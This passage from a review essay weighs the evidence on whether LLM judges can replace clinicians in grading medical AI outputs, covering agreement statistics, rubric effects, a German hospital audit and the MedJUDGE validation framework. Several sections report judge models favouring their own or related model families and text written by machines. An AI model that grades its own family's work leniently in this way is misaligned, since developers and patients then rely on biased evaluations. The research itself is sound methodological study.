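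That last result is weaker than it sounds, because one rater in seven has limited influence on the panel's figure and a small sample can hide a real change. The judge's scores also tended to equal the physicians' or exceed them by a point, and the team's version of the intraclass correlation ignores a constant difference of this kind. The 0.818 therefore means that the judge distinguished better summaries from worse ones much as the physicians did, but gave somewhat higher scores. On a second task, which used 31 lists of patients' medical problems, the correlation was 0.710.

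A non-inferiority test is a better way to show parity. Researchers decide how much worse than a physician the judge may be, then check whether the data rule out a larger shortfall. With too little data, the judge fails. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), a jury of ten models checked whether AI-written clinical summaries contained certain key facts. Its kappa with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29, and the jury passed the test. Parity is a reasonable conclusion for this task, although checking for given facts is one of the easier jobs for a judge.

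### Clinicians' own agreement as the yardstick

To judge whether a model can stand in for clinicians, we need to know how closely it agrees with them and how closely they agree with each other. Bedi and colleagues report both figures, as do Bentley and colleagues for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* (Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues, 2026) used a jury to mark answers to eye questions taken from YouTube comments. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and had a judge mark the answers. In the last two studies, the judge also saw a reference answer.

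Two further tests use HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria for a good answer. OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on a sample and got almost the same result, 0.707 compared with OpenAI's 0.709. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and tested nine judges, of which Qwen3.8-27B was the best.

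The studies use different measures. Krippendorff's alpha, in the VERA-MH row below, works like kappa but handles more than two raters. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right. The HealthBench figures are the average of the F1 for "criterion met" and the F1 for "criterion not met", so that the more common verdict does not dominate. On this average, a perfect judge scores 1 and a coin flip scores roughly 0.5.

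| Study | Items | Judge | Clinicians | Judge with clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues | 56 visit notes and answers to health questions | Jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B | 20, various specialties | Intraclass correlation 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 90 simulated conversations, five ratings each | GPT-4o | 6 mental health clinicians | Alpha 0.81 | 0.77 |
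| Bulla and colleagues, accuracy | 640 answers | Jury of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V3, with Llama-3.3-70B as tiebreaker | An ophthalmologist and a resident | Kappa 0.788 (ophthalmologist) | 0.664 |
| Bulla and colleagues, completeness | Same | Same | Same | Kappa 0.436 (ophthalmologist) | 0.572 |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,000 criterion checks | GPT-4.1 | Physicians, 6,200 grades | F1 0.707 | 0.681 |
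| Hisada and colleagues | 997 criterion checks on 77 answers | Qwen3.8-27B | Physicians, two per answer | F1 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Lasik and colleagues | 743 exam answers | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 medical experts | Kappa 0.649 | 0.921 |

The judge is ahead in five of the seven rows, but Bentley and colleagues compared it with the clinicians' consensus, so part of its lead comes from averaging, as GPT-4's did in the 2023 chat study. When they treated the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.77. This is good evidence that the judge is on par with a clinician, but not that it is better.

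All nine judges tested by Hisada and colleagues had a higher F1 than the physicians had with each other. The researchers offer a similar explanation for this gap, since a review group had settled the physicians' disagreements before the comparison. But one of the judges, GPT-6.1-Sol, missed the agreed overall score for an answer by 0.261 on average, where full marks are 1, which is more than the 0.235 by which two physicians differed.

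The eye study allows a fairer comparison because it also reports each pair of raters separately. On accuracy, the jury's kappa with the resident was 0.745, higher than the 0.664 between the resident and the ophthalmologist. The jury's kappa of 0.788 with the ophthalmologist is less impressive, because he had prepared the reference answers that the jury used. The researchers also added answers that the jury had marked wrong, so that right and wrong answers were about equally common. Kappa would probably be lower in ordinary use, where the jury accepted more than 95% of the answers from the three best models.

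Bedi and colleagues state the argument most openly, but their result is the weakest support for it. The 95% interval around the jury's 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The 0.47 is also for the average of two raters. For a single rater, it falls to 0.47 / (2 − 0.47), or about 0.31, and the clinicians' 0.43 falls to about 0.27. On the visit notes alone, the jury reached 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46.

BERTScore also scored higher than the clinicians in that study, 0.44 against 0.43. By the same argument, it could replace a clinician too, although it cannot reliably tell an error from a harmless paraphrase. Matching clinicians is too low a standard when they agree with each other this little.

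In the Polish study, the judge reached a kappa of 0.649 with the experts, but the experts reached 0.921 with one another, so the judge failed the test that its defenders propose. The same 0.649 would have nearly matched the doctors in the eye study, who reached 0.664 with one another on accuracy. The 0.921 comes from only 15 control items per expert, after the researchers had removed one expert as an outlier, but the gap is still large. The judge also accepted 270 of the 743 answers, while the experts accepted 220.

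OpenAI's test covers only part of what its grader does, because the physicians graded answers on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. In the set that Agnoli and colleagues used to grade Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation. Hisada and colleagues tested judges on conversation-specific criteria like these, which partly fills this gap, but they worked in Japanese and with other judge models.

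Other recent work mostly supports letting a model stand in for clinicians. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping analysis, found a median kappa of 0.78 between LLM judges and human experts across ten studies. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), an AI jury's scores matched the original expert panels' scores more closely than a second human panel's did. However, the second panel rescored only 30 cases, while the jury's comparison covered 300.

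### How a narrow task, a rubric and a reference help

Suppose a patient asks whether she may shower two days after an operation, and a chatbot tells her to wait a week. The judge's work becomes easier in stages:

1. If the developer asks only how good the answer is, the judge must recall what is normal after that operation, decide whether excessive caution is an error, and weigh accuracy against tone. Two surgeons might do this differently.
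2. A narrow task removes most of the weighing. The judge only has to accept or reject the answer, and all the questions concern a limited set of situations.
3. A rubric splits the verdict into small questions. Is the message within the chatbot's remit? Does the answer agree with the clinic's guidance? Does it leave out a necessary warning? It can also settle borderline cases in advance.
4. A reference supplies the medical knowledge. If the clinic's guidance allows showers after 48 hours, the judge can find the mistake by comparing two texts.

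Collaco and colleagues used all of these aids. Their judge followed a fixed sequence of decisions and received the patient's procedure, approved clinical guidance and worked examples. Two physicians had also tried the chatbot on 132 invented questions, and the team revised the judge's instructions wherever its verdicts differed from the physicians'. They then left the instructions unchanged for the real patients. They suggest that this structure partly explains the high agreement.

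Breaking a judgment into small questions seems to raise a model's agreement with experts a great deal. *RubricsTree* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating personal health assistants, compared broad scoring principles with a tree of yes-or-no criteria. Kappa with a panel of six experts rose from 0.431 with the principles to 0.787 with the tree. But some questions remain hard even in a short list. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns users with signs of psychosis, a jury of models reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, while kappa for single criteria ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

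The eye study shows a similar split. To judge accuracy, the jury had to check whether an answer contained clinically incorrect information or contradicted the reference answer. Judging completeness meant working out which medical questions the patient had asked and how many the answer addressed. A reference answer helps less with this, which may be why the jury did worse than the doctors on completeness.

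Each of these aids moves a medical decision from the judge to the people who write the rubric or the reference. Defenders can reasonably argue that this is the best use of scarce clinicians, because they write the criteria once and the judge applies them thousands of times. Croxford and colleagues stress that a judge given a poor rubric will do as badly as a human given one.

Errors in the rubric affect every verdict. Hisada and colleagues found that a translated HealthBench criterion still required answers about chest pain to give Brazilian emergency numbers. The judge applied the rubric correctly both times, but all 54 answers from the models they tested failed the original criterion, and 48 passed once it required Japan's number (119).

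References can also lead a judge to overlook other parts of an answer. Lasik and colleagues had a senior physician review 74 disagreements between the experts and the judge. The judge relied more on overlap with the reference than the experts did, and it often missed errors in unrequested material. The experts also objected to invented or misused medical terms that the judge accepted.

### From single texts to pairs of answers about images

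Nearly all of this evidence concerns text, and the judges scored or classified one answer at a time. A developer comparing two models on X-rays needs a judge that can read the X-ray and choose the better answer. GPT-4V did compare pairs of answers when it reached 77.3% agreement with people, but the images were not medical.

*MedRealMM* (2026) uses Chinese online consultations that include patients' images. Three judge models and a panel of physicians applied the same written criteria to answers by Claude Opus 4.7 in 200 cases. GPT-5's agreement with the physicians, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.768 on criteria for desirable content and 0.920 on criteria for faults. Both figures are high, but AC1 can be high simply because faults are rare. A judge can also learn from the written criteria what a good answer should mention, so the result is not strong evidence that the judges could read the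 images.

In *MedGEN-Bench* (2025), three clinicians from radiology, ultrasonography and pathology checked an image-reading judge, Lingshu-32B, on 1,000 cases. On an overall scale from 1 to 5, the judge's weighted kappa with the clinicians was 0.595, and its scores differed from theirs by 0.95 points on average. *MedGEN-Bench* calls this moderate agreement and says the judge and the clinicians are not interchangeable.

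Defenders reply to the objection about single answers that if a judge can score each answer, a program can compare the two scores and pick the answer with the higher one. The judge may rank answers more accurately than it scores them, because a constant error, such as giving every answer one point too many, doesn't change their order.

Random errors do not cancel. If the errors in the two scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the chance of ordering two answers correctly is:

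chance of the right order = Φ( d / (σ√2) )

Here d is the true difference between the answers, and Φ gives the cumulative probability under the standard normal curve. If all of the 0.95-point average difference in *MedGEN-Bench* were random error by the judge, σ would be about 1.2. The judge would then correctly order two answers about 72% of the time if they were a full point apart, and about 62% of the time if they were half a point apart. These estimates are rough, since some of the difference may be constant and the clinicians' scores also contain errors, but they suggest that rebuilt choices would be least reliable for similar answers.

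Bedi and colleagues already calculate win rates from scores on whole tests. A model wins a test if its score is at least as high as its rival's, and its win rate is the average over all tests and rivals. The clinicians in that study only gave scores, so the results do not show whether they would have picked the same winners.

Two other projects compared scores with clinicians' preferences. In *CRIMSON*, the judge matched three radiologists perfectly, which is the best support for the defenders' reply, although the judge compared only texts. The 2026 patient-education study tested the conversion on only 50 simulated cases.

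*DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. Three physicians and the AI judge gave most conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5, so they agreed closely on the general level of quality. But the rank correlation between judge and physicians was only 0.28 to 0.29 for each of three judge models, and the physicians could not reliably rank the conversations either. Scores like these can support a claim that two models are both good, but they are poor evidence about which is better.

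## The case that a model cannot replace clinicians

People who reject replacement accept most of the agreement figures that its defenders cite. They object that these figures average over verdicts of very different importance, so a judge can score well and still fail on the few verdicts that need a clinician. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) provides a clear example, though with text rather than images. Two physicians and a panel of three judge models labelled 95 conversations in which simulated emergency patients put pressure on a chatbot. On whether the chatbot gave in, the panel's kappa was 0.96 with one physician and 0.94 with the other. One physician also labelled 5 conversations as avoidance and the other labelled 10, but the panel never used that label. The result on giving in still holds, but a researcher who relied on the panel would have reported no avoidance.

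Some of the hidden errors are serious. In the suicide-risk study by Bentley and colleagues, where overall agreement was high, the clinicians' consensus included 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". The judge models matched 82 to 90 of these, so even the best, GPT-5.2, missed 15%.

The choice of statistic can also hide errors. Gwet's AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered scales. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a one-point miss gets 1 − (1/4)², or 94%, of the credit for an exact match. Suppose the experts give every summary a 4 and the judge gives every summary a 5. They never choose the same score, but chance agreement is only 0.47, so AC2 is (0.94 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.88, which counts as "almost perfect" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

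### The German audit

Pakull and colleagues published the most detailed search for such errors in November 2026. Their judges were six open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The models had 24 to 235 billion parameters, and one, Google's medgemma-27b, had extra medical training. They received only text, all of it from University Hospital Essen.

The team used four prompt set-ups. The first gave the judge only the criteria that the human raters had seen. The second added detailed rules from the raters' training manual, and the third added example judgments instead. The fourth took a majority vote among three models that used the plain criteria. The table shows chance-corrected agreement (AC1 or AC2), with the range across models and set-ups:

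| Material | Format | Experts with each other | Judges with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.87 |
| 97 summaries of nursing records | Mostly scores from 1 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.86 |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries | Pairwise comparison | 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | Pass-or-fail check | 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.88 |

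The researchers then picked one well-performing judge for each format and asked what would change if it replaced the experts. For scores, they picked gpt-oss-120b with examples. Although the agreement figures for scoring look high, its score differed from the panel's in 57.2% of cases (95% interval 48.5% to 64.8%).

The 57.2% sounds worse than it is, because a single expert also disagrees with the panel. The audit's benchmark for a human rater was an average error of 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries, so one expert would have changed many scores too. Most judges were about as good as that benchmark on the nursing summaries, but all of them were worse on the report summaries.

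The direction of the errors matters more. The judge overrated accuracy by 0.66 points on the report summaries and 0.56 on the nursing summaries, and underrated thoroughness by 0.48 and 1.05 points, respectively. For usefulness, it rated report summaries 0.54 points too high but nursing summaries 0.21 points too low. A developer could subtract a constant error, but a correction based on one kind of document could make the scores for another kind less accurate.

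Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges' scores diverged most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. This would be alarming if it meant the judges did worst on the texts with the clearest right answer, but it may partly reflect the measure used. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two distributions and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a judge gives a summary a 5 and four experts all give it a 4, the divergence is 1. If the experts instead give it 3, 4, 4 and 5, the divergence is only 0.55, although their median is still 4.

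The measure is therefore stricter where experts agree, as the researchers acknowledge. The judges' average error in raw points fell slightly as the experts' agreement rose. The judges were still inexact when the right score was clear, but the audit does not show that they were less accurate in those cases.

### Discharge summaries side by side

Every judge did worst at pairwise comparison. Four clinicians used five criteria to compare 35 discharge summaries written by doctors with a Qwen model's summaries of the same cases. Replacing the clinicians with gpt-oss-120b, which was given examples, changed the winner in 41.7% of decisions (95% interval 26.9% to 58.4%). The share ranged from 22.9% for the "human-written" criterion to 54.3% for clinical utility.

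Ties explain part of the disagreement. The judge never declared a tie, so it could not match the experts on the 8% of decisions they tied. In about another 34% of decisions, it picked the opposite winner.

The experts preferred the doctors' text in 84.6% of decisions, so a rule of always choosing that text, without reading either answer, would have agreed with them that often. The judge agreed with them in only 58%. Given how often the experts and the judge each chose each side, they would have agreed on about 59% of decisions by chance, so Cohen's kappa is roughly zero. AC1 is higher because its estimate of chance agreement is much lower when one side wins most decisions.

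The judges also reversed between 17% and 34% of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. Every judge agreed with the experts less often when the doctors' summary came second. For medgemma-27b, agreement fell from 54% to 30%, while for gpt-oss-120b it fell only from 50% to 48%.

Pakull and colleagues conclude that all the judges drifted towards machine-written text. Their main evidence is that moving the doctor's summary from first place to second shifted verdicts towards the model's summary far more often than towards the doctor's (32% against 2% for medgemma-27b, and 24% against 5% for Mistral's Magistral-Small). This evidence is weaker than it looks because a judge that prefers whichever text comes first would produce the same pattern.

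The judge gpt-oss-120b chose the model's text far more often than the experts did. Random mistakes could explain some of that gap, because they pull any lopsided preference towards an even split. But they would not normally push agreement below the 50% expected from a coin toss, and medgemma-27b agreed with the experts only 42% of the time, averaged over both orders. This hints that some judges do prefer machine-written text, but 35 pairs are too few to be sure.

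### Missed errors, rules and examples

The best judge on the pass-or-fail check was Qwen3-235B Instruct with detailed rules. It missed 10% of the sections in which an oncologist had found a major or critical error (95% interval 5% to 18%), and it raised many false alarms. With the same rules, a version of the model that reasons at length before answering missed 38% and the medically trained medgemma-27b missed 87%, so neither longer reasoning nor medical training made up for the lack of a clinician here.

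Detailed rules made scoring worse for all the models, which weakens the case for relying on a good rubric. Most judges rated the thoroughness of report summaries as well as a human rater did, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, when given rules, was off by an average of 1.67 points.

Pakull and colleagues suggest that this is because a written definition replaces the sense of "thorough" that a model learned in training with a specification it has to apply on the spot. An example keeps that sense and adjusts it. If a rule deducts a point for each missing finding that affects treatment, the judge needs clinical knowledge to decide which findings those are. A sample summary that experts scored 3 shows where they draw the line. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it.

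Examples improved pairwise choices for all six models, including by 14.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 10.1 for Qwen3-235B Instruct. Rules had mixed effects, from a gain of 9.6 points for Magistral-Small to a loss of 7.0 for Qwen3-235B Instruct.

In error checks, by contrast, four of the six models found a larger share of errors when given rules, while examples raised the share by 16.7 points for one Qwen model and lowered it by 14.8 for another. Rules may therefore be safer when a judge only has to decide whether a fault is present than when it has to rate a text on a scale. No set-up improved results in all three formats for any model, and the majority vote brought no clear benefit.

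Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, found that adding examples to the prompt did not reliably improve agreement with physicians in English either. Five physician-scored examples raised Qwen3-32B's agreement on some tasks but lowered it from 76% to 67% on consultation notes.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model may reach the same verdict as a clinician for a different reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a text answer to a patient's question leaves out something important. This is a hard test of medical knowledge because the judge has to know what belongs in the answer to notice what is missing.

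The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, a related medically trained model called OpenBioLLM-70B, and GPT-5 Mini. Their criteria ranged from a three-point scale to a checklist for each question. One dataset contained 540 answers about mental health and pregnancy, in which clinicians had marked omissions and rated how harmful each one was. The other contained 1,281 answers from HealthBench.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges' AUCs were 0.49 to 0.56 on the first set and 0.50 to 0.66 on the second. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review 90% to 92% of all answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

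Examples in the prompt made the judges call more answers incomplete, but did not help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. OpenBioLLM-70B's medical training did not help either.

DeLucia and colleagues then looked at cases where the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete. The two named the same omission in 24.6% of these cases, partly overlapping omissions in 45.2% and entirely different ones in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's comments called for advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who revised the answer from those comments would not have added the clinician's warning.

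The figures on reasons need more caution than the AUC. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether two reasons matched. No comparable figure exists for two clinicians, who might also name different omissions. The judge's points about exercise in pregnancy were sensible. For HealthBench, GPT-4.1 produced even the "clinician" verdicts, by applying criteria that clinicians had written.

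When the judges received the same criteria, their AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. The researchers exclude this result as circular, but it fits the defenders' claim that a judge does well once clinicians have written down what to look for. The near-chance result on the 540 answers is the strongest part of the study, because clinicians assessed those answers themselves.

Model judges also did poorly on completeness in other studies. In the German discharge summaries, the judges' AC1 for "complete" ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, compared with 0.51 among the experts. The jury in the eye study by Bulla and colleagues also did worse than the doctors on this criterion.

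A model also has trouble with other faults that take medical knowledge to spot. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with one physician on answers to medical questions, including some about images. Kappa was 0.71 for corrupted spellings but only 0.42 for misapplied medical terms and 0.44 for misread clues. One exception was errors that an answer stated with confidence, where kappa was 0.76. The study used only one physician, so it is unclear how well two would have agreed on the harder faults.

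### GPT-4o and the physicians in CLEVER

Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, found a marked difference between GPT-4o's rankings and those of medical reviewers. They work for John Snow Labs, which builds medical language models, and compared two of the company's models with GPT-4o on 500 new text cases. Physicians chose between the answers without knowing which model had written them. On clinical summaries, they preferred the company's small model for factual accuracy 47% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. GPT-4o then ranked the same kinds of answers, including its own.

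Kocaman and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o recognised and favoured its own answers. But they also write that GPT-4o preferred the company's small model, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They show the judge's results only in a chart. The physicians also chose separately on accuracy, relevance and conciseness, while GPT-4o combined all three in one ranking under instructions that stressed conciseness.

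The physicians also agreed very little with one another. When they compared the small model with GPT-4o on factual accuracy, the intraclass correlation for a single physician was between −0.10 and 0.14, depending on the method. Given this, the difference between GPT-4o's verdicts and theirs is almost no evidence about whether it could replace a physician.

### Replies to the German audit

The small number of discharge summaries is a fair criticism, because with 35 pairs the true share of changed winners could be anywhere from about a quarter to well over a half. Each pair also compared a doctor's text with a model's. A developer who compares two models has machine-written text on both sides, so a judge's preference for such text would matter less. The 41.7% figure is therefore not a good estimate of the error rate when a judge compares two models. But even the lower end of that range is above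 the 15.4% that always choosing the doctors' text would have given.

All four datasets also came from one hospital in Essen, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The broader finding, that agreement depends heavily on the criterion, does not seem limited to that hospital. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It also cites a multicentre study in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI judges.

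Another reply is that the experts' majority verdict is unstable. Agreement among the experts was only 0.50 on clinical utility, where replacing them changed the most winners, and a different panel might have reached different verdicts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians independently labelled the same 50 items, with a kappa of only 0.47. All four judge models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, but this is hard to interpret without knowing which clinician was right.

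The second human panel in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* makes it hard to treat a single panel as the truth. Its safety scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.52 for the AI jury's.

This reply works where experts disagree, but not for the report summaries, where the experts' agreement was 0.96 and every judge still had a larger average error than a human rater. It also doesn't explain much of the 10% of serious errors that the best error-checking judge missed, because the oncologists agreed well on which sections had errors.

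Finally, the audit tested no closed models, because European privacy rules restrict sending patients' data to outside companies. Buckley and colleagues helped fill this gap by having Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 score text answers that physicians had already scored. A model's score counted as agreement if it was within one point of the physicians' score on a 0-to-5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales.

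| Task | Best closed judge | Agreement with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in published teaching cases | GPT-5 | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning in "landmark" cases | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 67% |
| Treatment and management decisions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department diagnosis | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 88% |

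The best closed judge matched the physicians on three of the five tasks, which is better than the German results would suggest, but no single model did so on all five. Claude was the best judge on three tasks, yet it agreed with the physicians only 28% of the time on the landmark cases. A developer who chose Claude for its results on the other tasks would have had no warning of this. For the same answers to the landmark cases, Gemini gave an average score of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that, in pairwise comparisons of text answers, closed judges generally agreed with specialists on the best system but not on the order of the others.

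Buckley and colleagues also tested whether a judge model could learn the physicians' standards. They trained Qwen3-32B further on physician-scored answers from 2 to 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks and matched or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised agreement from 46% to 61%.

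So little training material cannot teach a model much medicine, and the untrained judge must have lacked something simpler, probably a sense of how this group of physicians used the scale. This weakens the claim, at least for scoring, that judges fail mainly because they lack a clinician's knowledge. Clinicians are still needed, because the trained judge also inherits the panel's biases and each new scoring scheme requires new physician scores. Even after training, the judge still performed worse than the physicians on management decisions about what to do next.

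## The case for using a judge only where it has been validated

In the tests by Buckley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best judge on some tasks and a very poor one on another. On the middle view, such variation is normal for a measuring instrument. A hospital laboratory checks a new blood analyser separately for each substance it will measure, and again after a repair. Similarly, a developer who has compared a judge with clinicians on a task can rely on it for that task, with the same model version, prompt and language, but needs to check again when any of these changes.

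A judge's performance can depend on the material it judges, the prompt, the language and the model version. In one study covered by *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 after the researchers had altered them. In other studies, small changes to a prompt made a judge stricter or more lenient, and judges did worse in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, than in English. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested two generations of the same Google model on text answers with the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a kappa of 0.595 with physicians and Gemini 3 Flash had 0.694, although the 95% intervals overlap.

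### What two reviews found

Two overlapping reviews from 2026 show that researchers have rarely made such checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. They concerned clinical decisions such as diagnosis and triage (54 studies), clinical text processing (28), medical questions (24), patient communication or staff training (22), and other topics (6). OpenAI's models served as judges in 90 studies, including 34 that used GPT-4o.

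*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies of judges that assessed AI-generated text, including radiology reports. Pointwise scoring was the main method in 42 of them and only 7 used pairwise comparison, so there is much less evidence on side-by-side judging. In 27 studies, all the judges came from OpenAI's GPT family.

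Human experts took part in 36 of the 49 studies, with a median of three experts, so at most 36 properly checked the judge. In some of those, experts only reviewed a sample of its output afterwards, which tends to make a judge look better.

The larger review's figures for agreement with experts come from at most 36 of the 134 studies, though others may have used different statistics. Raw agreement ranged from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, kappa from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10, and correlation from 0.40 to 0.94 in 13. Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%.

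According to Li, Akhtar and colleagues, only 3 of the 49 studies tested for position bias and only 1 for verbosity bias. None tested whether a judge's performance stayed the same over time, so there is almost no evidence on how long a validation can be relied on.

### The MedJUDGE tests and their pass marks

In response, Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose a framework called MedJUDGE. It sorts uses of a judge into three levels of clinical risk, from research to direct decisions about patients, and asks for more evidence as the risk rises. Three tests apply at every level:

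| Test | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Present the same content in different orders | Scores vary by less than 5% |
| Scale | Score the same content on different scales and convert the results | Scores vary by less than 5% |
| Length | Correlate scores with length among answers of controlled quality | Correlation below 0.2 |

Under the framework, a judge that fails any of these tests is unfit for the task, and a variation of 4% to 6% calls for a closer look. A second set of tests checks, among other things, whether the judge distinguishes minor errors from life-threatening ones and whether its scores change when the same text is labeled with a different model's name.

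The 5% limit is based on how little good general-purpose judges change their scores when the order of the answers changes, and on the errors of about this size that clinical laboratories accept in some measurements. But a laboratory can compare its result with a sample of known content, and nobody has shown that a 5% shift in a judge's score has consequences for patients similar to those of a laboratory error of that size.

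The limit is also unclear for pairwise comparisons, which produce choices instead of scores. If it means the share of verdicts that reverse when the answers are swapped, every judge in the German audit by Pakull and colleagues far exceeded it. Even a 5% reversal rate can matter. If those verdicts always favour the first answer and model A always comes first, A's win rate is 2.5 percentage points above its average over both orders. That difference is harmless if the two models are 20 points apart, but it could mislead if they are only 2 points apart.

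The length limit, a correlation of 0.2, comes from statistical convention, where it is the middle of the range usually called "small". At that level, length accounts for 4% of the variation in scores, which may still decide a comparison if one model writes much longer answers than the other. A small sample may also be unable to show that a judge is within the limit. If a developer measures a correlation of 0.1 on 100 answers, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.29, so the true correlation may be over the limit. It would take about 370 answers to rule that out.

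The tests are worth running, but their pass marks have no clinical basis yet. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call the pass marks starting points that need calibration on real clinical tasks. A better pass mark for comparing models would depend on how small a difference the developer needs to detect.

MedJUDGE also sets limits on the combined error of several judges. If three judges check different aspects of a text independently and each is wrong 15% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. If they instead judged the same question and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about 6% of the time. That rises to 11% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, so a panel of related models is a poor substitute for checking against clinicians.

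The framework's loosest limit, a 30% combined error rate, is weakly justified. It comes from HealthBench, where physicians' gradings matched with an F1 of at most 0.73. The researchers treat the remaining 0.27 as a rate of disagreement, but F1 is not a percentage of agreement, so subtracting it from 1 doesn't give that rate.

### Agreement, bias and abstention in German

Philipp and colleagues ran a fuller validation. They took 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use, and had five AI models answer each one, usually with a single term. Physicians and nine judge models, all shown the reference answer, marked every answer correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. Ten physicians marked a core set of 200 questions, and at least two marked each of the others.

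The team compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which avoids the unfair comparison in the 2023 chat study. The physicians' average kappa was 0.709, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.694. The weakest judge, Gemma 3 4B, reached only 0.327. A vote among the best combination of judges raised kappa by 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Five of the judges had also written the answers. Four of them accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. In five of six comparisons, judges also favoured answers from related models, by 4 to 12 points. These figures may overstate self-preference, because a judge that is lenient with every model would also accept more of its own answers. Still, a gap of this size could change which of two similar models ranks higher.

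Judges and physicians differed most in how often they abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 verdicts each, and seven of the nine judges abstained at most 0.51% of the time.

This is a problem for Pakull and colleagues' proposal to use judges as a first filter before clinicians review the text. If a judge never abstains, the filter needs another way to find doubtful cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* suggests disagreement between judges or low confidence as signals, but neither will catch an error that all the judges make confidently.

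### Screening judges before clinicians grade anything

Developers can find some faults in a judge without clinicians. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for an AI coach that gives dental hygiene students written feedback. Two small models, each in three versions trained on different amounts of data, answered 200 invented scenarios. Five judges scored the 1,200 answers on seven criteria, including correctness and safety. Three judges ran locally, and two were commercial (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol).

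The procedure has six stages:

1. Choose criteria that a judge can score with a rubric.
2. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
3. Check whether the local judges' scores correlate with the commercial judges' scores about as well as those correlate with each other.
4. Test whether any judge favours its own model family.
5. See whether the choice between the two candidate models stays the same when the judge changes.
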